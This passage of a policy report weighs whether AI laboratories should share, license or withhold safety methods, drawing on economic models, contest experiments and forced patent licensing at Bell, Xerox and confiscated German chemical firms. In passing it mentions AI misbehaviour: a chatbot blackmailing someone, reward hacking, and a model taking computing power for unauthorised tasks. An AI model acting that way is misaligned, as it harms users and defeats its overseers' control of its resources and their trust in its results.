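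Tsoy attributes the difference to the quadratic costs in this model and to its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. With these costs, the specialist in the example adds 0.25 when there is no rule, however little the generalist has done, so a generalist that does less has a less safe product and earns less revenue. The rule removes that penalty by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's firms make up the shortfall even without a rule because they have a target for total safety, so a legal minimum below that target changes nothing.

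When the firms agree on payment also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they fix the revenue split before anyone invests, and a generalist that invests nothing still collects its half. In Tsoy's model, firms negotiate the fee after seeing the provider's safety work, and they pay less for a model that leaves them more of that work to do. A regulator considering a duty only on the firms that adapt a model would therefore want to know when those firms agree their prices with the provider.

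A rule that covers both companies can raise both safety and profits. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A private promise would not achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would go back to adding 0.25 once the generalist had reached 0.5. A provider might therefore support a law that requires it to hand over a minimum amount of safety work, as long as the law also binds its customers.

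### When a catastrophe would hit every company

Before these models existed, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described AI safety as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A company may want the whole industry to be careful but fear losing ground if it is careful alone. They thought companies were more likely to cooperate when they trusted each other, when all of them gained a lot from cooperating, and when a company that cooperated alone would lose little. They also thought cooperation was more likely when a company gained little by exploiting the others' care, and when everyone would suffer badly if nobody cooperated. Their recommendations included joint work by companies on shared research and engineering problems.

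The last two conditions correspond to a small e and a large s in the previous section's worked example, where e was what a company earned by being safer than its rival and s was its shared accident cost. For the collision fix, s was only a quarter of a, the company's saving from having fewer accidents of its own. If an accident would ruin every company alike, a company loses as much from a rival's accident as from its own, so s equals a. Research is then 2a under free sharing and a + e under secrecy, so sharing increases research whenever a is greater than e.

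That is encouraging, but the companies in the worked example could not choose how fast to build dangerous products. When companies are racing, the threat of a shared disaster may do little to restrain them. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of such a race by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In the model, as more firms enter the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the outcome to be bad for them on average, because they might win, and quitting would not protect them from a disaster caused by a rival.

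Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development in an invented scenario with three laboratories. Each laboratory takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each wants the prize for arriving first. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months.

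The laboratories in Gan's model choose how much computing power to put into making models more capable, while the amount they devote to safety is fixed. In one variation, every racing laboratory must raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under the common rule. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so none of these figures is a forecast. However, they suggest that subsidising safety research could leave most of the danger in place if it comes mainly from haste.

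Gan also finds that if all laboratories published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, and each one's research would advance every rival's model as well as its own, so each would bear all the danger its research added. Discouraging research does harm in most industries, but here the research itself is the danger. Gan warns that real releases fall short of this ideal because they are late and incomplete and reach foreign competitors.

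Whether firms restrain themselves also depends on how dangerous the technology is. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk a common disaster whenever the more advanced firm's technology exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back to let safety knowledge catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself. Holding back is harder when a rival can hide its progress for a while and build a lead.

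In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, which gives firms another reason to want a good safety method to spread. But the model assumes that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate and costs firms nothing, so it does not address who would do the research or whether anyone would do less of it if sharing were compulsory.

### Whether safety work is worth sharing or hoarding

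People who work on AI safety disagree about what a laboratory will want to do with a safety method once it has one. The optimistic argument is that customers can compare chatbots' capabilities more easily than their safety. Customers switch when one chatbot fails at a task and another succeeds, but serious safety failures are so rare that a laboratory can hardly prove its model is safer than a rival's. If the rival's chatbot blackmails someone, customers may therefore turn against AI in general. On this view, e is small and s is large, so laboratories should share safety work even while they keep capability work secret, though they will still do too little safety work.

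*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that its author calls partly speculative, makes the opposite case. Corporate customers pay for reliability, so a laboratory that could call itself the only safe one would have a selling point. Some safety techniques also make a model more useful, such as those that stop reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A laboratory that expects stricter laws might withhold its methods to be the first to comply.

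The essay also gives a motive for withholding safety methods that is unrelated to winning customers. If a laboratory published a method that works but costs too much to use, people might ask why the laboratory doesn't use it. Laboratories can also have innocent reasons for not publishing. Writing up research takes time, and some findings would help attackers, so an unpublished method is weak evidence of hoarding.

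A reader's comment under the essay suggests a way to tell which safety methods laboratories will hoard. Customers have good reason to pay for protection against everyday failures, but little reason to pay a particular supplier to lower the risk of human extinction, because they share that risk with everyone else whichever supplier they choose. A customer who did care about that risk would want the laboratory to publish its method. Hoarding should therefore be common for methods that prevent everyday failures and rare for methods that prevent only catastrophes.

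Many methods both reduce danger and improve the product. In reply to the optimists, the essay gives the example of a model that takes computing power for tasks nobody authorised. This may be a sign of serious danger, but it also wastes the customer's money, so a laboratory that could prevent it would have a better product. The optimists' argument seems sound for the narrow class of methods that only reduce danger, but it is doubtful that many of the methods laboratories develop belong to it.

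According to the essay, laboratories required by law to publish safety research might relabel it as capability work or do less of it. The essay also mentions an advantage of secrecy that the economic models leave out. A laboratory that cannot copy its rivals' safety work has to employ its own safety team, which may then understand the methods better and apply them more carefully.

### Warnings that reveal progress

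Disclosing safety findings can reveal a company's capabilities to competitors, so even an AI company that wants to make the world safer may hesitate to share what it has found. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that an unreleased model had discovered serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders fix them, it also revealed to competitors what the model could do.

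*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the choice facing a laboratory with evidence of a danger. If it publishes a warning, defenders can reduce the danger, but a rival may speed up its own research. The warning doesn't directly reveal the laboratory's progress, but advanced laboratories come across dangerous capabilities more often, so the rival treats it as a hint that the laboratory is advanced. Advanced laboratories also lose more when a rival speeds up, because their lead is more valuable. So if two laboratories have the same evidence and the same cost of reporting, the more advanced one is more likely to withhold a warning.

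A hypothetical example has 2,000 cases in which a laboratory has found such a danger, and the laboratory is advanced in 1,400 of them. The following values are Ding's, except for the return to warning. Preparing a warning lowers the laboratory's payoff by between 0 and 12, with every amount equally likely. If a rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1. The rival gains from speeding up only if there is more than a 60% chance that the laboratory it is chasing is advanced. The return to warning is set at 3.3, which includes the laboratory's own benefit from a lower accident risk and any subsidy.

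If the rival never speeds up, every laboratory with a cost below 3.3 will warn. That group consists of 385 advanced laboratories and 165 others. Since 70% of the warnings come from advanced laboratories, the rival should speed up after all.

If instead it always chases, an advanced laboratory will warn only if its cost is below 0.3, and a less advanced one only if its cost is below 2.3. Then 35 advanced laboratories and 115 others warn. Only 23% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, so chasing is not worthwhile.

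The only stable outcome is for the rival to speed up half the time. Then 210 advanced laboratories and 140 others warn, exactly 60% of the warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival has no reason to change. Ding's first theorem gives the general rule. When warnings of this kind would tempt a rival at all, it speeds up with probability b/b†, or with certainty if that is more than 1. Here b is the return to warning and

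b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

The losses from being chased, K_H and K_L, are 3 and 1. The share of advanced laboratories among those that find a danger, q, is 0.7, and the rival's threshold, u, is 0.6. So b† is 6.6, and 3.3/6.6 is one half.

The table compares this with a subsidy that doubles the return and with a confidential channel that lets a laboratory warn defenders without the rival knowing. The channel reaches fewer defenders, so its return is 3.0 instead of 3.3. The last row is based on the assumptions that a public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, a confidential report lowers it by 1.8 points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4 points.

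| In 2,000 cases | Return of 3.3 | Return of 6.6 | Return of 3.3, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings from advanced laboratories | 210 | 420 | 240 |
| Public warnings from other laboratories | 140 | 280 | 160 |
| Confidential reports | – | – | 110 |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 175 | 700 | 40 |
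| Change in expected accidents | −3.5 | +7 | −12.4 |

The larger subsidy doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one sets off a chase, so the number of chases quadruples. The expected number of accidents rises from 3.5 below the level without warnings to 7 above it. A regulator who looked only at the published warnings might still think the policy was working, because there would be twice as many, with the same 60% coming from advanced laboratories.

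A smaller subsidy does help. With no subsidy, the return in this example is 0.75 and warnings prevent about 2 accidents. Warnings prevent the most accidents, almost 4, when the return is about 2.5. Ding also shows that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk when a laboratory's only reward for warning is its own protection from a shared accident. The laboratory would suffer from the accident too, so it would not warn if it expected the chase to cause more harm than the warning prevented.

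The confidential channel works mainly through its effect on public warnings. It lets an advanced laboratory avoid the rival's attention by giving up 0.3 of its return. If the rival sped up more than 10% of the time, an advanced laboratory's expected loss would exceed 0.3, so all advanced laboratories would report confidentially. Only less advanced laboratories would then warn in public, and the rival would have no reason to chase them. The rival therefore speeds up only 10% of the time, and both kinds of laboratory report more often.

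Under the same assumptions, if the law made all 2,000 laboratories publish, 70% of the warnings would come from advanced laboratories, the rival would always speed up, and expected accidents would rise by 20. If the law made them all report confidentially and nothing leaked, expected accidents would fall by 36. These totals assume that the laboratories would keep looking for dangers as hard as before, but they might search less if they had to report whatever they found.

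Ding's model covers warnings about hazards, not transfers of safety methods. In the model, a warning contains no technique and does not make the rival's own system safer. A laboratory that shared a method would make its rival safer and might also help it build stronger models. The figures for compulsory warnings therefore do not show what a duty to share methods would do.

### Sharing discoveries to prevent a race

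A race leader might also share its discoveries in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a competition between states in which the leader shares some of its technology with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue the most dangerous kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries get this help in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

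The leader and the laggard may be unable to trust each other with a deal based on money, even though it would seem simpler than sharing knowledge. The laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing. If the leader promised regular payments instead, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

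When the prize for winning is large, the bargain between the leader and the laggard works only if the gap between them is moderate. A laggard that is close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while one that is far behind poses too little threat for the leader to offer it anything. The bargain can work even if the two sides monitor each other imperfectly.

In the patent and spillover models, the developer wants money for letting a rival use its work. In Stafford and Trager's model, it wants less competition, and it could accept that in exchange even if no court would enforce a licence. But their model does not include spending on safety, and the leader shares useful technology in general. A safety method might be worth less in such a bargain, because a laggard that has agreed not to build the dangerous system has less use for a way of making it safe.

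### A price for an alignment method

None of these models includes a royalty that one laboratory pays another for an alignment method, meaning a way of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. They also don't compare a compulsory licence with free release. The provider in Tsoy's model charges for safety work, but only as part of an AI system it sells to its own customers.

Models of ordinary inventions could mislead a regulator of AI safety, because they assume that a rival wants the invention. Suppose an alignment method would reduce a rival's expected loss from a catastrophe by 4 but slow the rival's model, at a cost of 6. The rival would refuse the method even if it were free. The method's developer would also gain 4 if the rival used it, since the catastrophe would hit both companies. The developer could therefore pay the rival 3 to install the method, the reverse of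 a royalty, and both would be better off by 1.

Requiring the developer to share this method for free would achieve nothing, but requiring every laboratory to use it would protect the public without the payment. If a method also makes models more useful, as a cure for reward hacking would, the rival would want it and the developer would lose customers by giving it away, so a royalty makes sense again. A regulator would have to know which kind of method it was dealing with before choosing between a duty to share, a duty to use and a licence fee.

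## Experiments that vary the sharing rule

The economic models predict that a developer will often do less research if it has to give the results away. Comparing real companies is a poor way to check this, because those that share their work differ in many other ways from those that don't. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different sharing rules. The experiments so far have used software contests, word games and simulated patents rather than safety methods.

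### A programming contest with open code

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports a two-week contest on TopCoder, where programmers compete to solve problems. Harvard Medical School supplied the task of writing a fast and accurate program to work out which gene segments make up a genetic sequence. The contest attracted 733 people, 44% professionals and the rest students. The organisers ranked them by skill, divided the ranking into consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one person from each set to each of three groups.

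In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In a second, everyone could read every program's full code as soon as its author submitted it. The third group followed the first rule for a week, then switched to the second.

Each group had $1,000 a week in prizes. In the closed group, the five best programs earned prizes of between $50 and $500 each. In the open group, the top five shared $500, and the other $500 went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

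| | Closed until the end | Open from the second week | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness discouraged people from taking part. In the open group, 14% submitted anything, compared with 19% in the closed group. Participants reported working an average of 10.0 hours in the open group and 14.1 in the closed group, which implies totals of about 330 and 650 hours. The open group still produced the best program by a wide margin.

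It managed this because its members did not have to rediscover what others had already found. Of the 33 people who submitted programs, 30 read other people's code, and they looked at 34 programs each on average. Members built on each other's improvements, which is the saving Spence described. In the closed group, people spent much of their time on approaches that were never going to score well.

Openness reduced the variety of approaches, and Boudreau and Lakhani warn that an open group might settle on a decent approach and miss a better one. They also say that the better result under openness is not a general finding. They had only one group per rule, so a single gifted programmer could have decided the top score. The group that switched halfway makes a fluke less likely, because it came between the other two on every measure in the table except the median.

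The Innovation Growth Lab, which promotes trials of innovation policy, concludes that sharing early is probably more useful when people already know an effective solution, and that sharing at the end is probably more useful when they don't. By that reasoning, early sharing would suit a driverless-car fix whose principle is clear, such as staying put after a collision. It would be less suited to the search for a way to make very capable AI systems honest.

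Openness did little for the typical participant. The median score in the open group was 11, slightly below the closed group's 13, even though people in the open group could easily look at the best code. Some people may have stopped before the good programs appeared. Typical performance matters more for safety than for gene sequencing, because a pedestrian may meet any company's car, while a hospital needs only the best sequencing program.

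Two features of the contest limit what can be inferred from it about a duty to share. First, the open group's contributors were eligible for payment from the organisers, so the rule resembled a state-funded reward more than unpaid sharing. The rule also halved the top prize, which may explain part of the fall in effort. Second, the closed group had to reveal its code at the end, so the contest compared early sharing with late sharing rather than with lasting secrecy.

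### A word game with licence fees

*Intellectual Property Rights Hinder Sequential Innovation* (Brüggemann, Crosetto and colleagues, 2015 working paper, published in *Research Policy* in 2016) reports an experiment in which inventors could charge each other. At the University of Göttingen, 192 people played a game like Scrabble in 48 groups of four. Players bought random letters, then either made a new three-letter word or added one letter to a word that somebody in the group had already made. A player who extended a word earned the full value of the longer word. In an English version, a player who made "cat" would earn 5 tokens, and another who added an *h* to make "chat" would earn 9.

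In half the groups, players could charge up to 100% of the value they had contributed to a word. If the maker of "cat" charged 60%, the maker of "chat" would keep 6 tokens. In the other groups, every word was free to extend, which amounts to mandatory free sharing. Half the groups under each rule could also chat with each other.

Among groups that could not chat, those with free sharing created an average of 288 tokens of value after the cost of letters, and those with fees created 205. Among groups that could chat, the averages were 252 and 189, but chance could more easily explain this difference (p = 0.094). Players facing fees made more short words and fewer extensions. They also favoured their own words, even when extending another player's would have paid more after the fee.

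Fees did not lead players to invest more, but investment was close to the game's limit under every rule. Each player could buy one letter per period for 25 periods, so a group of four could buy at most 100. On average, groups bought between 80 and 86.

Groups that set low fees created no more value than groups that set high ones. If people dislike paying any fee, capping a royalty may do little to spread a method. However, the groups chose their own fees, so those with low fees may have differed in other ways. Testing the effect of a cap would require an experiment that imposes one.

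Inventors also lost very little by sharing freely in this game. The maker of "cat" collected 5 tokens immediately, nobody else could make "cat", and the player who made "chat" took nothing from the maker of "cat". The game therefore had follow-on innovation but no imitation. Unlike the companies in the earlier worked example, these players had no customers to lose by sharing.

### Simulated patents and compulsory licences

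In *Patents and the Regress of Useful Arts* (2009), Torrance and Tomlinson had first-semester law students play a 30-minute business game in groups of five. The students invented products by combining letters, and each combination had a hidden price. Eight groups could patent their inventions, eight could either patent them or make them open source, and eight played in a commons where anyone could make anything.

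The commons groups invented 103 different products on average, compared with 84 under patents and 77 under the combined rule. The gap between the commons and the pure patent system could be due to chance (p = 0.128). The difference in use was much clearer, with commons groups making 659 products in all and patent groups making 316.

The game's rules disadvantaged patents. Patents and lawyers cost $20 each, while the average four-letter product sold for $16. A product's price also stayed the same no matter how many players sold it, so copying did not hurt the inventor. In *Patent Expertise and the Regress of Useful Arts*, Tomlinson and Torrance repeated the comparison with experts in patent law and open innovation. They found no significant difference in the number of inventions, but the differences in production and wealth remained.

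*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Patents* (Torrance and Tomlinson, 2011) reports a later version of the experiment that came closer to testing a compulsory licence. It varied what a patent owner could win in court. An injunction stops a rival from using the invention. If the court awards only damages, the rival can keep using it and pay, much as it would under a compulsory licence. Twelve groups played under each rule.

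| What the patent owner could win | Different products invented | Total products made |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction and damages | 29.5 | 194.5 |
| Injunction only | 36.5 | 256.6 |
| Damages only | 45.3 | 482.3 |
| Nothing | 109.8 | 644.3 |

Replacing injunctions with damages nearly doubled production but had no clear effect on invention (p = 0.35). However, the expected damages were low. When both sides had the same number of lawyers, the owner won half the time, and the average award was 1.4 times the product's value. Even a copier who was sued every time would expect to pay only 70 cents for each dollar of sales, before legal fees.

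Other games have produced different results. Brüggemann and colleagues describe one by Buchanan and Wilson in which players searched for valuable colours. Players created the most when they had property rights, but prices also rose. In another game, by Dimmig and Erlei, patents made little difference to research.

### What carries over to safety research

Sharing reduced effort in only one of the three main experiments, the TopCoder contest. That was also the only one where people could easily spend their time on something else, and where a rival could take a programmer's prize by improving on their code. The word-game players and law students were already at their sessions and lost nothing when others copied them. A company is more like a TopCoder programmer, because it can move its engineers to another project and can lose customers to a rival that uses its method. The contest is therefore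 the best guide to whether sharing would raise or lower a company's effort.

The experimental evidence is a poor guide to the size of the effect. How people respond to a $500 prize for two weeks of spare-time work is weak evidence of whether a company will fund a safety team for five years. Over a longer period, companies might learn that sharing is unprofitable and cut their research further, or they might learn to reward each other for sharing. In the word game, average fees rose as play went on, which suggests that cooperation faded, but the players knew when the game would end.

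TopCoder programmers also got an exact score for every program they submitted, which isn't available to a carmaker trying to prevent a very rare kind of collision. If every company read the others' code and judged it by the same imperfect test, they might all adopt a method with the same hidden fault. The loss of variety did no visible harm in the contest, but in this case it could be dangerous.

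These experiments posed no risk to outsiders and measured success by players' scores or earnings, so they leave out the main benefit of spreading a safety method, which is preventing harm to others. Engineers who know that withholding a fix could kill someone may also share more willingly than a student in an experiment who holds a valuable word.

Participants also had almost no way to keep secrets, because the word game listed every word on every player's screen and the patent game showed every action. Even so, Boudreau and Lakhani note that programmers in the open group may have delayed submitting work to keep it from rivals. A company under a duty to share could do the same, or publish code without the tests that others need to use it. Participants in the experiments complied almost completely, so a real mandate would probably spread methods less than the experimental rules did.

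### Laboratory AI races

Recent experiments on AI races include danger but not sharing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game in which each player repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more each round. The winner took a large prize but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

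Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They then looked for other patterns among 338 players. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game, with up to five players. Models that made unsafe choices at similar overall rates responded differently to their rivals, and some models could recall the rules but not keep track of the race.

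Players in these races cannot discover safety methods, so they have none to share, and a setback harms only a winner. The finding about falling behind still suggests testing whether a trailing company would have less reason to cut corners if a shared method let it be safe without slowing down.

### A direct test

A direct test could combine the TopCoder format with a real safety task. Programmers would compete in groups of four for six weeks, and each programmer would run a small chatbot business. They would divide their time between making the chatbot more useful and writing a filter to block dangerous advice. Every week the organisers would test the chatbots with new kinds of dangerous question and count each harmful answer as an accident.

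The organisers would randomly assign each group to one of three rules. Under the first, programmers could keep, sell or give away their filters. Under the second, they would have to license them at a fixed royalty, and under the third, they would have to publish them for free. The organisers would also vary what the simulated customers know and how they react. In half the groups, customers would switch to whichever chatbot was safest. In the other half, they would be unable to tell which was safest, and an accident at one business would drive customers away from all four.

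This design would fix weaknesses in the earlier experiments. Programmers could leave at any time for another paid task, so they could stop doing research if a sharing rule discouraged it. Each accident would reduce a donation to a charity, so the harm would fall on someone outside the group. Programmers required to share their code could still do so late or explain it badly, and the organisers would record whether rivals managed to use it. The main result would be the total number of accidents across all four chatbots, but the organisers would also report the hours spent on filters.

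The three rules and two kinds of customer make six combinations. In the word game, the value that groups created under the same rule typically varied by about a quarter of the average. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 25 groups per combination for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. That comes to 150 groups, or 600 people, fewer than signed up for the TopCoder contest.

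The economic models predict that compulsory free sharing would sharply reduce work on filters when customers switch to the safest chatbot, but would reduce it little or not at all when one accident hurts every business. If work fell equally in both cases, the models would be wrong about why companies cut back, and the case for basing royalties on the customers a developer loses would be much weaker.

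## Patent data from forced licensing

Governments have several times made companies open their patents to others, usually to weaken a monopoly or to punish a wartime enemy. These companies had engineers, customers and profits to lose, and economists can follow the effects for years rather than the two weeks of a contest. In economic models, such an order should lead other firms to invent more but may lead the owner to invent less. Patent records are good evidence of the effect on other firms but much weaker evidence of the effect on the owner.

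### How the comparison works

A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so economists count citations to measure follow-on innovation. Inventors must still cite a patent after an order forces its owner to license it freely, so the count remains usable. Patents receive fewer citations as they age, which would distort a simple before-and-after count, so the studies compare the opened patents with similar ones not covered by any order.

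Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, did this for the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most American telephones. They matched each Bell patent with other patents from the same year and technology class that had collected equally many citations before 1949, when the government sued Bell. They found matches for 4,533 Bell patents. Their estimates imply these averages:

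| Citations per patent per year from other companies | 1949–54 | 1955–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 |
| Similar patents | 0.183 | 0.119 |

Citations to the similar patents fell by an average of 0.064 per patent per year. If citations to the Bell patents had fallen as much, they would have ended at 0.115 per patent per year. They ended at 0.135, which is 17% higher, or one extra citation a year for every 50 patents.

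The method assumes that the two groups would have moved together without the order, as they did until 1954. One check is to look at companies that already had patent agreements with Bell, so the order gave them nothing new. These companies, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, did not start citing Bell's patents more, as they should have if Bell's fields had simply become more promising.

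### The Bell decree

In 1956, Bell owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities, and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made over 90% of telephone equipment. The government had sued to separate the two. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell's laboratories, lobbied to keep the company whole. The case ended in a settlement that required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3% of all US patents then in force, royalty-free and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. Bell could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

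Before the settlement, Bell had charged licensees between 1% and 6% of their sales price, with lower rates for companies that offered their own patents in exchange, but small companies had few to offer. Watzinger and colleagues found that citations from young and small firms and individual inventors rose by 32%. Citations from everyone else rose by about 6%, which could easily be chance. The first group accounted for around 70% of the total increase. By this measure, most of the benefit went to firms that would have struggled to negotiate a licence.

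The rise in citations began in 1955 because Bell had proposed compulsory licensing the year before and the press had begun to report the talks. It faded around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. If the order affected all 7,820 patents equally, it produced about 1,000 extra citations over that period.

The 17% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 7% to 28%. An earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the increase in citations at 7%. The abstract of the published study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) kept the main finding, a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications, but gave no percentage. The American Economic Association's summary of the published article, *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), dates the start of the rise to 1956 and values the extra patents at up to $5.8 billion,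 compared with $5.7 billion in the working paper. Both values are upper limits because they assume that nobody would have made the later inventions without free access to Bell's.

The working paper also reports a count of all new patents in narrow technology fields, which was about 25% higher in fields where Bell had opened at least one patent. This is weaker evidence than the citation counts because fields with a Bell patent already had several times as much patenting as the others, and the gap began to widen in 1953, a year before Bell proposed compulsory licensing. However, the increase continued long after the Bell patents had expired, as one would expect if newcomers had used them to get started.

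Almost none of the extra citations came from telecommunications, the industry the government was trying to open. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. A witness told Congress that a free patent was useless with "no market in which you can sell the product". Bell's monopoly lasted until 1984, when the government broke up the company. Watzinger and Schnitzer report in *The Breakup of the Bell System and Its Impact on US Innovation* that telecommunications patenting then rose by 19%, thanks to companies unconnected with Bell. Bell's successors patented less but produced no fewer top inventions.

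Free licences therefore helped companies that lacked only permission to use the patented technology. A new driverless-car company with a free licence to a collision detector would still need cars, test data and a permit to operate.

### Why Bell kept doing research

After the decree, Bell cited its own older patents about a third less often than expected, by the same kind of calculation, although from a low base. Adding Bell's own citations to everybody else's still leaves an increase of about 13%, but the evidence for this total is weaker.

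Bell's research as a whole barely slowed. AT&T's research spending held steady at about 0.5% of its operating revenue from 1949 to 1960, and the staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 to 12,000 during the 1950s. Bell patented slightly less than it would have if it had kept its share of patents in each field. It also shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

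Bell had unusually little to lose from sharing its patents, so its example may not show that companies in general keep inventing when they have to share. Regulators set its telephone prices to give it a permitted return on its capital, so its profits depended little on royalties. The decree barred Bell from the other industries where firms were using its patents, so those firms could not take customers from it there, and in telecommunications they had almost nobody to sell to. In the earlier worked example, e was the business that a company won by being better than its rival. For Bell, e was close to zero, and the models predict little loss of research in that case.

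Investors do not seem to have been worried either. By early 1954, as the settlement took shape, AT&T's shares had outperformed those of comparable companies by about 11%, and they did not fall when the decree was issued. The company had avoided a break-up, and it could still earn royalties on new patents.

Bell did respond where it had money at stake. It had to license patents issued before 24 January 1956 for free, but not later ones, so in 1955 it began to delay its pending applications at the patent office. A law that made companies share every safety method finished before a certain date could cause similar delays. These could do more harm than delays to telephone patents, because people may die for lack of a safety method.

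### Xerox and its competitors

The order against Xerox is a better test of how forced licensing works between direct competitors. In 1972, Xerox had about 95% of the US market for plain-paper copiers, held more than 2,000 patents and refused to license them to other makers. A 1975 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, required it to license them all. According to Gilbert (2019), a competitor could choose any three patents to use for free and would pay at most 1.5% of its sales for the rest. These terms closely resemble the compulsory licences with capped royalties in the economic models.

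Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, compared technology fields where Xerox had held a large share of the patents with related fields where it had held few. The order led other companies to file about 160 more patents a year, an increase of 1.4% in the technologies concerned. Unlike in the Bell case, the increase came from within the copier industry. Mamrak attributes this difference to the fact that mainly patents had kept competitors out of copiers, while Bell's control of the customers had also kept them out of telephones.

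Nearly all the extra patents were Japanese. Companies such as Canon and Ricoh already knew a good deal about photocopying and used the newly available technology in small desktop machines, a market that Xerox had hardly served. American firms and small Japanese firms did not patent significantly more. In the published article, *Patents, Antitrust, and Innovation*, Mamrak again finds that Japanese competitors drove the effect. So the order helped capable competitors with their own plans for the technology, whereas opening Bell's patents had mostly helped newcomers.

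Xerox itself filed between 16 and 30 fewer patents a year than a weighted average of similar companies, mostly Siemens. Part of that drop may have come from Xerox patenting a smaller share of its inventions rather than doing less research. The order also covered any copier patent that Xerox obtained until 1981, which made a new patent worth less to it and gave it more reason to keep an invention secret. Mamrak therefore treats the fall in patents as an upper limit on the fall in Xerox's research. The comparison is also shaky because Xerox's patenting had jumped by about two thirds in 1973, for unknown reasons.

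ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, thinks the government punished Xerox for succeeding. ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025) points out that Xerox had built its position by inventing and had a profit margin of only 11.1% in 1968, just below the American average. By return on shareholders' equity, however, it was the country's 17th most profitable company at about the time of the lawsuit. The objection still raises a serious question about incentives, because Xerox had spent more than it earned throughout the 1950s on developing its first successful copier. To know whether licensing orders discourage that kind of gamble, economists would have to study small companies deciding whether to take it, and a study of Xerox after 1975 covers a company that had already succeeded.

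### Confiscated German patents

During the First World War, the United States confiscated the American patents of German companies, including more than 4,500 on chemicals. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American firms at below-market royalties. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, identified 727 chemical patents that the foundation licensed, which belonged to 336 narrow fields. They compared the number of new patents by American inventors in those fields with the number in nearly 7,000 other fields of chemistry.

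American inventors produced between 20% and 25% more patents in the licensed fields, depending on the calculation. The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. American chemists had been far behind German chemists, and German patents left out some of the information they needed. At a trial in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug by following a confiscated patent and failed.

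American firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. To test this, Moser and Voena repeated the calculation using the number of confiscated patents available for licensing, instead of the number actually licensed, and found an only slightly smaller effect. They found no increase among French inventors, who could not get the licences. For the chemical company Du Pont, one of its own licences had about four times the effect of a licence held by another firm, which suggests that companies learned mostly by making the products themselves.

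The German inventors matter more when judging a duty to share, because they lost their rights. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, collected nearly 80,000 chemical patents issued by the German patent office. Before 1918, German inventors applied for an average of 10.8 patents a year in each field where the Americans later licensed their work. Afterwards, they applied for about 3 more a year than expected from the trend in other fields, an increase of 28%.

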